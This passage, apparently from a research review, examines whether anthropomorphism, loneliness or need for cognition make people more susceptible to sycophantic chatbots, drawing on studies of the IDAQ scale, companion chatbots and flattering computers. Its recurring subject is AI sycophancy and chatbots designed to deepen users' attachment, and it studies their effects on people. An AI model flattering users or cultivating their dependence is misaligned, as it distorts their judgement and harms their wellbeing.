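Helen's score, the sum of all 15 ratings, is 38 out of a possible 150. The average in *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism*, which compared younger and older adults, was about 47, so her score is a little below average.

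The full questionnaire has another 15 items that do not count towards the score, in which people rate how good-looking, active, useful, lethargic or durable things are. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory-of-mind in brain and behaviour* gives the example of rating how lethargic the average camera is. These control items help researchers spot people who give high ratings to everything. If Helen did that, her 38 might reflect how she uses rating scales rather than what she thinks about minds.

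The scored items agree with one another reasonably well. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this kind of reliability (1 is perfect), was 0.80 in the study that gave the camera example and 0.87 in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*. Scores also seem fairly stable over time. Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley describe the differences between people as stable, and *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* reports good agreement between repeated tests.

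The 2010 research also found that people with high IDAQ scores showed more moral concern for nonhuman things, placed more trust and responsibility in them, and were more open to social influence from them. Openness to social influence is the closest of these to susceptibility to sycophancy. If people who see a mind in a robot care what it thinks, praise from a chatbot might well matter more to them too. But the research took place more than a decade before people were asking chatbots about personal matters, and being open to influence in general is not the same as giving in to flattery.

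Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley left gaps in their report of how they developed the questionnaire. The IDAQ meets nine of the 13 guidelines that the HRI Scale Database uses to assess scales. The researchers did not list all 40 of the items they started with, explain how they decided how many groups the items formed, or report how strongly each item was related to its group. They also had fewer than ten participants per item when they first tested the questionnaire. It may still be a good questionnaire, but these problems make it harder for others to judge whether the final 15 items were the right ones.

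### Problems with using the IDAQ for chatbots

The most obvious problem is that the total can hide how someone views machines. Of Helen's 38 points, 30 come from animals. Someone who gave 15 points to technology, 15 to animals and 8 to the rest of nature would have the same total despite attributing three times as much of a mind to machines. Researchers could separately score the two dimensions listed in the database, animals and non-animals, but the second would still combine machines with mountains and trees. It is also doubtful whether thinking a cheetah has emotions is anthropomorphism, since cheetahs may have them.

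Some researchers use only the technology items. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* describes one such version and a further adaptation with items specifically about robots. Using only the technology items removes the questions about animals, but the original technology items are still a problem because they cover cars, television sets, ordinary computers and the average robot. Helen could reasonably believe that her television has no emotions and that a chatbot might have some.

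The answers also tend to be low. An average of 47 out of 150 is about three points per item, and that includes the questions about animals, so the average for machines is probably lower. If most people answer 0 or 1 to the questions about machines, the questionnaire can't distinguish people who are certain that no machine could have a mind from those who merely doubt that a car has free will. Any correlation with other measures then depends heavily on the minority who gave higher ratings.

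Another criticism concerns the wording. In *The 6-item specific object anthropomorphism scale*, David, Stowe and colleagues (2025) argue that abstract measures may be hard for both children and adults to understand. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* makes a similar point about the IDAQ, contrasting it with measures of more intuitive thoughts and habits. People's habits can be quite different from their considered opinions. In a survey that Waytz and colleagues cite, 79% of people scolded their computers for not doing what they wanted, but presumably few of them would have said, if asked, that the computer was conscious.

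Direct and indirect measures can give opposite results. In *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism*, younger adults averaged about 53 on the IDAQ questionnaire and older adults about 40. But the older adults were more sensitive to emotion in nonhuman faces in a task that measured their responses without asking for an opinion. The two methods may measure different things, and it is unclear which is more relevant to someone chatting with an AI without thinking about whether it has a mind.

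Researchers sometimes confuse a general tendency to anthropomorphise with what a person thinks of a particular machine. The synchronization study measured the two separately, using the IDAQ for the general tendency and another questionnaire for participants' views of the robot they had just met. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, instead adapted an earlier scale by Waytz and colleagues to ask whether chatbots have qualities such as intentions, beliefs and emotions. The answers are opinions about chatbots, so if people who score higher on such a scale trust chatbots more, a lifelong tendency to anthropomorphise isn't necessarily the reason.

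A warm conversation with a chatbot could raise a person's ratings of robots and computers, much as it could have improved attitudes towards AI in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Anyone using the IDAQ to test susceptibility should therefore give it to people before the conversation, preferably several days before.

### Alternatives to the IDAQ

The main alternative is the Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, which asks about everyday thoughts rather than abstract beliefs. It has 20 items, half about childhood and half about adulthood. For example, people rate how much they felt as children that their toys were sometimes in a bad mood, and whether they sometimes wonder if a computer is running slowly on purpose because they shouted at it. In the pandemic study, its items were even more consistent with one another than the IDAQ's, with an alpha of 0.93. A shorter version has nine items,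 but only four are about adulthood, and memories of toys may have little to do with how an adult responds to a chatbot.

The scale by David and colleagues instead consists of six simple statements about one specific object. A researcher could presumably adapt it for a chatbot and get clearer answers than from questions about the average robot. But it would again measure a person's view of one thing, so it could not replace a measure of the general tendency.

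A study of sycophancy would ideally measure both people's general tendency to attribute minds to machines and whether they see a mind in the chatbot being studied. Measuring the general tendency in advance would show whether researchers can identify susceptible people before they have ever used a chatbot. With the second measure, researchers could test whether the people who see a mind in the chatbot are the ones it influences.

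### How well do IDAQ scores predict responses to machines?

The evidence so far suggests that IDAQ scores only weakly predict how people respond to robots. In *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, a study of robots designed as pets, people with higher scores were more receptive to the robots as companions, but the correlation was only 0.21. The scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in receptivity and about 6% of the variation in how alive the robots seemed.

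Results for other objects are mixed. In *Predictors of explicit and implicit anthropomorphism in house facades*, 305 people in Germany, Canada and Denmark completed a short version of the IDAQ, and their scores did not significantly predict how much they anthropomorphised house fronts.

The most relevant result for language models comes from *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), which compared people's responses to models writing in Standard American English with their responses to models writing in African American English or queer slang. The researchers expected people with high IDAQ scores to see the models more positively and rely on them more. In the comparison between Standard American English and African American English, IDAQ scores had little to no correlation with how positively people saw the models or how much they relied on them. The researchers suggest that people's responses may have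 depended more on the situation, such as how well the model performed and how familiar its language was.

This doesn't rule out a link with susceptibility. In the equation introduced earlier, a trait can increase sycophancy's effect even if it is unrelated to how much people generally rely on a chatbot. But the proposed reason to expect a link is that people who score high on the IDAQ see more of a mind in the AI. That reason is much weaker if the IDAQ barely predicts how people perceive a language model.

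Even if the hypothesis is right, it would be very hard to confirm with the IDAQ if IDAQ scores correlate only weakly with mind attribution. Suppose that each extra standard deviation of mind attribution to a chatbot adds 0.3 points to the effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right. Suppose also that IDAQ scores correlate at 0.25 with mind attribution, which is about what the study of robot pets found for how alive the robots seemed. If IDAQ scores are related to susceptibility only through mind attribution, each standard deviation on the IDAQ would add 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 points.

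The live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues had 800 participants and could reliably detect a difference of about 0.32 points in a single test. Because halving the difference to be detected quadruples the required sample, detecting 0.075 points would take roughly 15,000 people. Asking participants directly how much of a mind they see in the chatbot would reduce that to about 900, if the question measured it accurately. We could therefore learn very little about whether mind attribution matters from a null result for the IDAQ in an ordinary experiment.

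### How many people see a mind in a chatbot?

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). About 43% chose 1. The other 57% chose a higher number, so one could say that most people think ChatGPT might be conscious.

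That would be misleading, because the median rating was 6, and many of the people in the majority gave ratings only slightly above the bottom of the scale. The average was higher, at 21.5, because a smaller number of people gave high ratings. Those people are the most relevant to susceptibility, but the sample of 410 included few of them.

The way researchers ask the question probably explains much of the apparent disagreement between surveys. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) concludes from earlier polls that most people do not believe current AI has subjective experience, although many think future systems might. In *Who's Sorry Now*, about 66% of participants emphasised that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions, consciousness or autonomy. These findings are compatible with those of Colombatto and colleagues, because someone who rates ChatGPT at 5 out of 100 would probably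 answer "no" to a yes-or-no question.

People also distinguish between parts of a mind. Colombatto and colleagues asked about 20 mental states, ten related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as happiness and fear. Ratings averaged 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Asking whether someone "sees a mind" in a chatbot therefore combines two judgements that most people keep apart, and these judgements may affect trust in the chatbot differently.

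Opinions may have changed since the researchers collected these data in July and August 2024, because chatbots have become far more capable, though more capable chatbots do not necessarily convince more people that they are conscious. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes a similar survey from 13 months earlier, in which ratings were higher. Only a third of people in that survey completely ruled out consciousness in ChatGPT, and the median rating was 16. The two surveys are not exactly comparable, because the later one also included a task in which people received advice from ChatGPT. But that task is unlikely to explain why the ratings fell, since people who did it first gave slightly higher ratings, if anything.

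*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* describes an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which people talked to a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as if it were sentient. The conversations did little to persuade them that it was, and they tended to regard its expressions of feeling as a pretence.

It is harder to establish who gives the high ratings. Colombatto and colleagues did not use the IDAQ, so their data cannot show whether people who generally anthropomorphise are the ones who think ChatGPT is conscious. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that, in earlier research, people more familiar with AI attributed more consciousness to language models. This doesn't quite fit the three-factor theory, under which people should rely less on comparisons with humans as they learn about a nonhuman thing. Perhaps using a chatbot every day teaches people very little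 about how it works. People who see a mind in chatbots may also enjoy them more and therefore use them more, and a survey can't easily separate these explanations.

People may also differ in ways that no single score could capture. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey about conversations with language models in which the same feature of a reply made some people more inclined to see consciousness and others less so. When a chatbot writes that it is moved by a user's story, for example, one person might take this as a sign of feeling and another as a script. The IDAQ measures how much people anthropomorphise, as if everyone responded to the same signs and differed only in how strongly. If people respond in opposite directions, adding warmth to a sycophantic reply could make the chatbot seem more humanlike to one user and more mechanical to another, even if both had scored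 38.

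## Are lonely people more likely to see a mind in a machine and to depend on it?

Lonely people may be slightly more likely to see a mind in a machine, but the largest study designed to test this found little or no link. There is somewhat better evidence that people with few social contacts turn to chatbots for company, and that loneliness and dependence on chatbots tend to occur together. Nobody has shown that loneliness causes the dependence, or that sycophancy affects lonely people more than others.

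### Loneliness and gadgets

The main early evidence that lonelier people anthropomorphise more comes from *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008). In the first of its three studies, chronically lonely people attributed more human qualities to gadgets. In the other two, the researchers briefly made people feel lonely and found effects on belief in supernatural beings and on how people saw pets. The third study also suggested that bad moods in general do not have the same effect.

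Only the first study in this paper was about machines. It measured loneliness rather than changing it, so it could not show whether loneliness makes people see minds in machines or the reverse. Psychologists still often cite the paper as showing that loneliness is the cause.

Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016), in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, repeated the gadget study with 178 people, considerably more than in the original. They also measured attachment anxiety, a preoccupation with closeness combined with sensitivity to signs of rejection. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*, participants read about four gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls off the nightstand, and rated how humanlike each one was. Lonelier people gave higher ratings, as in the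 original study, but attachment anxiety predicted the ratings better than loneliness did. Attachment avoidance, another form of insecurity about relationships, did not predict them.

Bartz and her colleagues also ran an experiment. Before rating the gadgets, some participants thought and wrote about someone they were close to and trusted, while others did the same about an acquaintance. Those who had thought about someone close rated the gadgets as less humanlike. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the questionnaires provide, but similar experiments have had mixed results. According to PsyPost's *social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots*, Dang and Liu found that people who felt more connected saw robots as more humanlike, although the participants only imagined the robots from pictures, descriptions or a very short video.

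### The failed replication

The largest test is a Registered Report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data. This prevents researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the results, and journals from rejecting a study because it found no effect. In *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) asked 885 Americans about loneliness and about gadgets, pets and supernatural beings. They found "weak-to-no empirical support" for the original result.

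A study of 885 people has an 80% chance of detecting a tiny correlation of about 0.09. Any link between loneliness and anthropomorphism therefore seems to be small, if the ratings measured anthropomorphism well.

In *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Chambers (2024) recommended the study and published its peer review. The reviewer was most concerned that anthropomorphism scores were low. Low scores can hide differences between people, as with the IDAQ. Suppose loneliness correlates at 0.20 with people's underlying tendency to anthropomorphise, but four in five people give every gadget the lowest possible rating. The correlation in the data would be only about 0.13.

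Weakly related items make this worse because they make each person's average rating less reliable. If only half of the variation in these averages reflected real differences between people, the correlation would fall again, to about 0.09. Even a study of 885 people would fail to detect a correlation that small one time in five.

But there are two reasons not to dismiss the failed replication. First, the ratings were good enough to detect a different link. Using the same gadgets, Xiao and colleagues found that people attributed fewer human qualities to the ones they thought they could control. Second, the original study and the one by Bartz and her colleagues used similar ratings, so if the ratings were poor, their positive results would be doubtful too.

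The gadgets were also the ones from 2008, and people may have become used to such things since. The reviewer called this a trap, because critics can blame outdated materials if a replication uses the original ones, and deny that it is a true replication if it uses new ones. For our purposes, it is better to ask about chatbots, which can hold a conversation and so are much more plausible company than an alarm clock.

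### Loneliness and other measures of anthropomorphism

A few newer studies report correlations between loneliness and other measures of anthropomorphism. The table lists these correlations with approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the sample sizes.

| Study | People | What they rated | Correlation with loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* | 217 Chinese adults | Everyday objects | 0.22 (0.09 to 0.35) |
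| The same study | 145 Chinese adolescents | Everyday objects | 0.21 (0.05 to 0.36) |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 78 American adults | The companion chatbot Replika | 0.03 (−0.19 to 0.25) |

The first two correlations come from the Anthropomorphism Questionnaire and count only its questions about present thoughts. With the questions about childhood included, the correlation among adults fell to 0.08 and was no longer significant. Autistic traits may also explain part of the link among adults, because people with more of these traits tended to be lonelier and to anthropomorphise more.

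The Replika result is the most relevant, but its sample of 78 people is too small to rule out either no link or a correlation as high as those in the Chinese samples. Even a correlation of 0.2 would account for only 4% of the differences in how much people see a mind in a chatbot, so loneliness is a weak predictor of it.

### Lacking company and wanting it

The Replika study, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, also measured how much people wanted company. On the first day, before participants knew what they would be doing, they rated statements such as "I want or need company right now". These ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with how humanlike participants later found the chatbot, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. Chance would not easily produce a difference that large, even with so few people.

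People can be lonely without wanting company. After years of loneliness, for example, someone may have given up on other people. Someone with plenty of friends may also badly want to talk to one of them tonight. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that loneliness questionnaires miss this wish for company. The stronger result for attachment anxiety in the gadget study fits that explanation, because anxiously attached people want closeness and worry about losing it.

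The study's control group played word games instead. Some of them attributed human qualities to the games, but wanting company did not predict who did so (0.07). This makes sense if people who want company see a mind mainly in things that can offer it.

The evidence that wanting company predicts anthropomorphism comes from one small sample. Guingrich and Graziano also searched 29 measures for the best predictors of anthropomorphism, and the wish for company remained in both of their statistical models. But in the more cautious model, people's existing opinions about AI mattered more. In the other model, people with better social health saw the chatbot as *more* humanlike, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a lack of good relationships caused anthropomorphism. With 29 candidate predictors and only 78 people, some of these results are probably flukes.

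### Using chatbots for company

Many people now use AI for company, and most of them have friends. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. About 33% had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. But about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% had all used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have had a strong in-person friendship.

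Adults report similar use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, although only 4% did so daily. They mostly used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and heavy users of AI were 11 times more likely than others to have sought such support. Perhaps many people start using a chatbot for work or homework and only later talk to it about their lives.

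*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters. Users with fewer close contacts were slightly more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using the site, and were more willing to tell chatbots personal things, but they did not use the chatbots more intensively overall. Single people were slightly less likely than others to give companionship as their main reason.

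What people say about their use can differ from what they do. Only 12% of these users gave companionship as their main reason, but 51% described their chatbot with terms like "friend" or "romantic partner". Among the 237 people who shared their conversations, the researchers found no link between a person's number of close contacts and the proportion of their conversations about companionship. Zhang and colleagues also counted contacts rather than measuring loneliness. So lonely people probably do seek company from chatbots more than others do, but the difference may be modest, and most people who seek it have friends.

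This matters for sycophancy mainly because lonely people may be exposed to more of it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that found sycophancy most often in relationship advice. If lonely people discuss their relationships with chatbots more often than others do, they could receive more sycophantic responses, even if those responses affected them no more than anyone else.

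### Dependence on chatbots

Dependence means more than frequent use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured emotional dependence by asking people how distressed they felt without the chatbot and how much they felt they needed it. It separately measured "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that harms a person's life.

In their trial, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than those who spent less, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores.

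The trial randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and the topic. Participants chose how long to talk, averaging about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. The link between heavy use and loneliness is therefore a correlation, like one from a survey, and does not prove that heavy use makes people lonely.

Even the comparison between text and voice is less reliable than it seems. Fang and colleagues reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But voice users tended to talk for longer, about 6 minutes a day compared with 4 for text users. Matching them on time therefore compares fairly typical voice users with unusually keen text users, so the groups are no longer alike. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes the same trial as finding no significant effect of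 the assigned conditions.

The trial provides little evidence that lonely people become more dependent. Loneliness at the start strongly predicted loneliness at the end, but Fang and colleagues highlight predictors of dependence other than loneliness, such as earlier use of companion chatbots. People who scored high on a measure of attachment to others tended to become lonelier, but the researchers do not report that they became more dependent. The researchers describe all these results as exploratory.

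Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, tested the link more directly by surveying 666 adults in China who used AI companions. Their measure of dependence included failed attempts to cut down and feeling irritable or anxious without the AI. Loneliness had a correlation of 0.19 with both dependence and how humanlike people found their companion. Finding the companion humanlike correlated much more strongly with dependence, at 0.56.

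That larger number is partly due to overlap between the two sets of questions. The dependence score includes an item on whether the AI "really understands me as a person", and two of the humanlikeness items are about whether it understands what the user says and feels. Anyone who feels understood by their companion will tend to score higher on both.

When Liu and colleagues adjusted for how humanlike people found the AI and how far it met their psychological needs, loneliness no longer predicted dependence (0.02). Loneliness could still matter, though. Lonely people may come to depend on an AI companion because they get more out of talking to it. In that case, adjusting for how well the AI meets their needs would remove the effect of loneliness from the estimate.

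The paper's title refers to a more specific result, that dependence rose more steeply with need satisfaction among lonelier people (0.41) than among less lonely people (0.23). But among users of the five companion apps named in the survey, this interaction was smaller and no longer significant. It was much stronger among the 83 people who mostly used some other product, so an eighth of the sample accounts for much of the result. Attachment anxiety produced almost the same interaction as loneliness, and since anxiously attached people also tended to be lonely, the two are hard to separate in this survey.

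Liu and colleagues recruited through online communities for users of AI companions, so they probably missed people who had tried a companion and lost interest. Lonely people in that group would be evidence against the hypothesis.

### Does loneliness cause heavy use, or does heavy use cause loneliness?

Suppose Tom's closest friend moves abroad in March. Tom feels lonely and starts talking to a chatbot in the evenings. By June, he is turning down invitations because the chatbot takes less effort, and he has become lonelier. A survey in June would show that Tom is lonely and uses a chatbot heavily, but not that each contributed to the other or that both began with his friend's move.

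Following people over time only partly solves the problem. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article on an app company's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later chatbot use. Each may have caused the other, or something else, such as a divorce or a period of depression, may have gradually increased both.

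Guingrich and Graziano tested whether chatbots cause loneliness by randomly assigning people to either talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. A study of this size can reliably detect only fairly large differences, of roughly 0.45 standard deviations, so Replika might still have had a smaller effect in either direction.

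After one and two weeks, people in the chatbot group wanted company more than people in the control group (1.95 compared with 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week). The groups had not differed at the start, and by the end of the third week they no longer differed significantly. Talking to a chatbot may have reminded people of the company they were missing, or the word games may have distracted the control group from wanting company.

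Few participants showed signs of dependence. Four weeks after the study, 22% of those who answered a follow-up survey had kept using Replika, compared with 62% who had kept playing the word games. But participants were paid to try a companion chatbot, and people who seek one out may respond differently.

A chatbot's design can also affect how attached people become. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to versions of a model that were more or less "relationship-seeking", which meant how much personality, humour and personal interest in the user they showed. After four weeks of short weekday conversations, users of the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But their social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connection, differed from that of people who had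 used the colder versions by only 0.04 standard deviations (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10).

So an AI can make people more attached to it without noticeably changing how lonely they are, at least within a month. These results are averages across British adults and don't show whether lonely people were the ones who became attached. Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness before the trial began, so their data could help answer that.

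### Does sycophancy change lonely people more?

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether lonely people are more susceptible to sycophantic AI, by measuring people's loneliness and then randomly assigning them to a sycophantic or a neutral AI. The studies of companion chatbots measured loneliness but did not vary sycophancy, and the main experiments on sycophancy do not report results by loneliness.

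In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the strength of people's social networks, the nearest proxy for loneliness, did not significantly moderate any primary outcome. This is only weak evidence against the idea that isolated people are more susceptible, because the trial could reliably detect only large differences.

Guingrich and Graziano divided the chatbot users into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47, based on loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism, social health and mental health conditions. The more vulnerable group did not report that the chatbot had affected their social lives more than the other group did. But with groups this small, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 standard deviations or larger. It also relied on people's own judgments of how a chatbot had affected them, and people may not notice if flattery has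 made them more stubborn in an argument.

Loneliness could make people either more or less susceptible to sycophantic AI. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the neutral AI felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points on average. With the sycophantic AI, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction with their social lives. A lonely person may already feel poorly understood by other people, so they might easily feel better understood by a sycophantic AI. But someone who has come to distrust people's kindness may not trust a chatbot's much either.

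The experiment would be feasible. If each standard deviation of loneliness added 0.2 points to sycophancy's effect on how right people feel, researchers would need about 2,000 people from the general population to have a good chance of detecting it, based on the precision of the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues. If they instead recruited equal numbers of people 1.5 standard deviations above and below the average for loneliness, about 900 in total would be enough.

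## Does enjoying careful thought protect people from flattery by an AI?

People who enjoy careful thought may be somewhat better protected against an AI's mistakes, partly because they consult it less, but there is little evidence that this protection extends to flattery. Nobody seems to have measured people's need for cognition (how much they enjoy careful thought) and then randomly assigned them to a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The nearest evidence comes from studies of robots, older computers that flattered users, and AI that gives wrong answers. There is also a mathematical argument that sycophancy can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly.

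### The need for cognition scale

The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced the need for cognition scale in 1982. People rate how well a series of statements describes them. One statement is about preferring complicated problems to simple ones. Another is about finding new ways of thinking unexciting, and agreeing with it lowers the score. The original scale had 34 statements, but recent studies of robots and AI have used versions with only five or six.

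The need for cognition scale measures how much people enjoy thinking rather than how well they do it, so a brilliant student who avoids thinking outside exams could score low. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people this scale, a two-minute intelligence test and questionnaires on other traits. In their first study, no two of these measures correlated more strongly than 0.19 in either direction. Such short measures are unreliable, so the true correlation between enjoying thought and being good at it could be higher, but the two are clearly not the same.

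Need for cognition also differs from need for closure, which is the wish for a definite answer and a dislike of ambiguity. A person can have both. Someone who loves crosswords, for example, may enjoy the thinking and still hate leaving one unfinished. Need for closure could matter for sycophancy because agreement from an AI offers a quick way to settle a question.

### Two ways it might protect people

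Under the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, people who enjoy thinking should more often correct a first impression that a chatbot has a mind. They may then care less about its praise.

The other argument comes from the elaboration likelihood model, Petty and Cacioppo's theory of persuasion. "Elaboration" means thinking through the reasons in a message. People who are willing and able to do this are persuaded mainly by good reasons (the "central route"). People who are tired, distracted or uninterested rely more on cues such as whether the source is likeable (the "peripheral route"). People with a high need for cognition are more willing to think a message through, so pleasantness alone should influence them less.

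Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job to open a café. If it replies only that her plan is brave and inspiring, a careful reader will notice that it has given her no reason to think the café will succeed. It could instead mention that the rent is low, that she has worked in restaurants and that the nearest competitor has just closed. All of this might be true, and thinking hard about it could make her more confident, so she would also need to ask what the chatbot had left out.

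Under the elaboration likelihood model, careful thinkers should therefore respond less to praise but may respond more to a strong one-sided argument. The second effect matters because one-sided facts did the most to change attitudes in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues. An experiment that combined praise with one-sided facts might find no overall effect of need for cognition because the two effects cancelled out.

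### Careful thinkers and robots

The evidence on mind attribution mostly contradicts the first argument. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, showed 353 French speakers photographs of the humanoid robot iCub in everyday situations. For each one, people moved a slider towards either a mechanical or a mental description. In one case, the mechanical description was that iCub had lost its balance, and the mental one was that it had tried to cheat by looking at an opponent's cards.

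People with a higher need for cognition chose the mental descriptions more, with a correlation of 0.22 for scenes in which the robot was with people and 0.26 for scenes in which it was alone. Spatola and colleagues had used the correction argument in their introduction to predict the opposite. They later explained the result with another part of the three-factor theory, suggesting that people who enjoy thinking also have a stronger wish for predictability. That is plausible, but a theory that can explain a correlation in either direction is little help in predicting what to expect from chatbots.

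The same people also rated how far iCub had qualities related to agency, such as being self-reliant. These ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with need for cognition, but this is probably too high, because some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which would raise both scores. The separate statements about disliking thought provide a rough check. If the true correlation were 0.45, dislike of thought should correlate at about −0.45 with the same ratings, but the correlation was only −0.06. Averaging the sizes of the two correlations largely removes the effect of this tendency to agree and leaves about 0.25. That is close to the slider results, which the tendency should not affect.

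The same team reported a weaker link in *The Phenotypes of Anthropomorphism and the Link to Personality Traits* (2023). Among 509 people, those with a high need for cognition rated iCub's agency about 0.15 points higher on a seven-point scale than those with a low need. This may understate the difference, because the researchers adjusted for groups they had formed from people's ratings of the same robot.

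One explanation is that people who enjoy thinking come up with more elaborate stories about what they see. They can think "trying to cheat" describes a photograph better without believing that the robot has a mind. Wanting to make sense of things does not seem to be enough by itself. Cantarero, van Tilburg and colleagues (2022), in *The efficient measurement of individual differences in meaning motivation*, found almost no correlation (−0.07) between this desire and IDAQ scores among 308 Americans.

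Researchers also disagree about whether people respond to machines socially out of habit or because they believe the machines have human qualities. The University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies* describes earlier findings on this question as mixed. Careful thought might interrupt a habit, but it won't necessarily change the mind of someone who has already thought about the matter and concluded that a chatbot has feelings.

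These studies are evidence against the idea that people who enjoy thinking see less of a mind in a machine. They cannot show whether those people are easier to flatter, because none of the studies tested flattery or whether the robot influenced anyone.

### Flattering computers

Researchers began testing flattery by computers long before modern chatbots. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer to test whether its flattery affected them the way a person's would. Communication researcher Eun-Ju Lee later examined whether the effects depend on how people think.

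Lee (2010), in *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?*, compared people who scored high and low on "rationality", meaning a preference for analytical thinking. This is similar to need for cognition but may not be the same. Flattery made less analytical people less likely to accept the computer's suggestions, but did not have this effect on more analytical people.

In Lee's second experiment, people found a flattering computer more socially attractive than one that made generic comments, but they were also more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answer. This extra suspicion disappeared when people had to do another task at the same time. That fits the elaboration likelihood model, because people need spare attention to ask why a computer is flattering them. It also suggests that circumstances matter, not only traits, so someone who would question a chatbot's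 praise at a desk might accept it while cooking dinner.

People can evidently enjoy flattery while distrusting it. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that even obviously manipulative compliments can work, so recognising flattery may not be enough to resist it.

In *The more humanlike, the better?* (2010), Lee had people play a trivia game with a computer that spoke in a recorded human voice or a synthetic one, and gave either flattering or generic feedback. People followed the computer's suggestions more when it had the human voice, but only if they were less analytical or more intuitive. This is some evidence that analytical thinkers rely less on superficial cues. However, the human voice did not make flattery more effective, so thinking style affected how people responded to the voice, not to the praise.

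These are the most direct tests of flattery and thinking style, but Lee's computers praised people and then suggested answers of their own, which a suspicious person could easily reject. A sycophantic chatbot instead usually repeats people's own opinions back to them, so to reject its answer, they would have to doubt something they already believed.

### Wrong answers from an AI

Shaw and Nave's experiments are the best recent evidence on need for cognition and AI advice. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles that each had a tempting but wrong answer. In one well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot for help, and it gave either the correct answer or, with equal confidence, the tempting wrong one.

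In the first study, 359 people did the puzzles in a laboratory. People without the chatbot got 45.8% right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was programmed to be correct and 31.5% right when it was programmed to be wrong. They asked it for help on just over half of the puzzles and followed its wrong answers about four times in five.

People with a higher need for cognition did better on the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. Each extra standard deviation multiplied their odds of answering correctly by 1.86 and reduced their odds of using the chatbot by about a third. But it did not reliably change whether they followed the chatbot's answer once they had asked for it (odds ratio 0.74, 95% interval 0.36 to 1.51). In the second study, of 485 participants, people with a higher need for cognition again followed the chatbot slightly less, but the result was still compatible with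 no difference.

There is clearer evidence that need for cognition reduces exposure than that it reduces susceptibility. People who enjoy puzzles may prefer to solve them without help. They may also be better at puzzles, which could explain some of their success when the chatbot was wrong.

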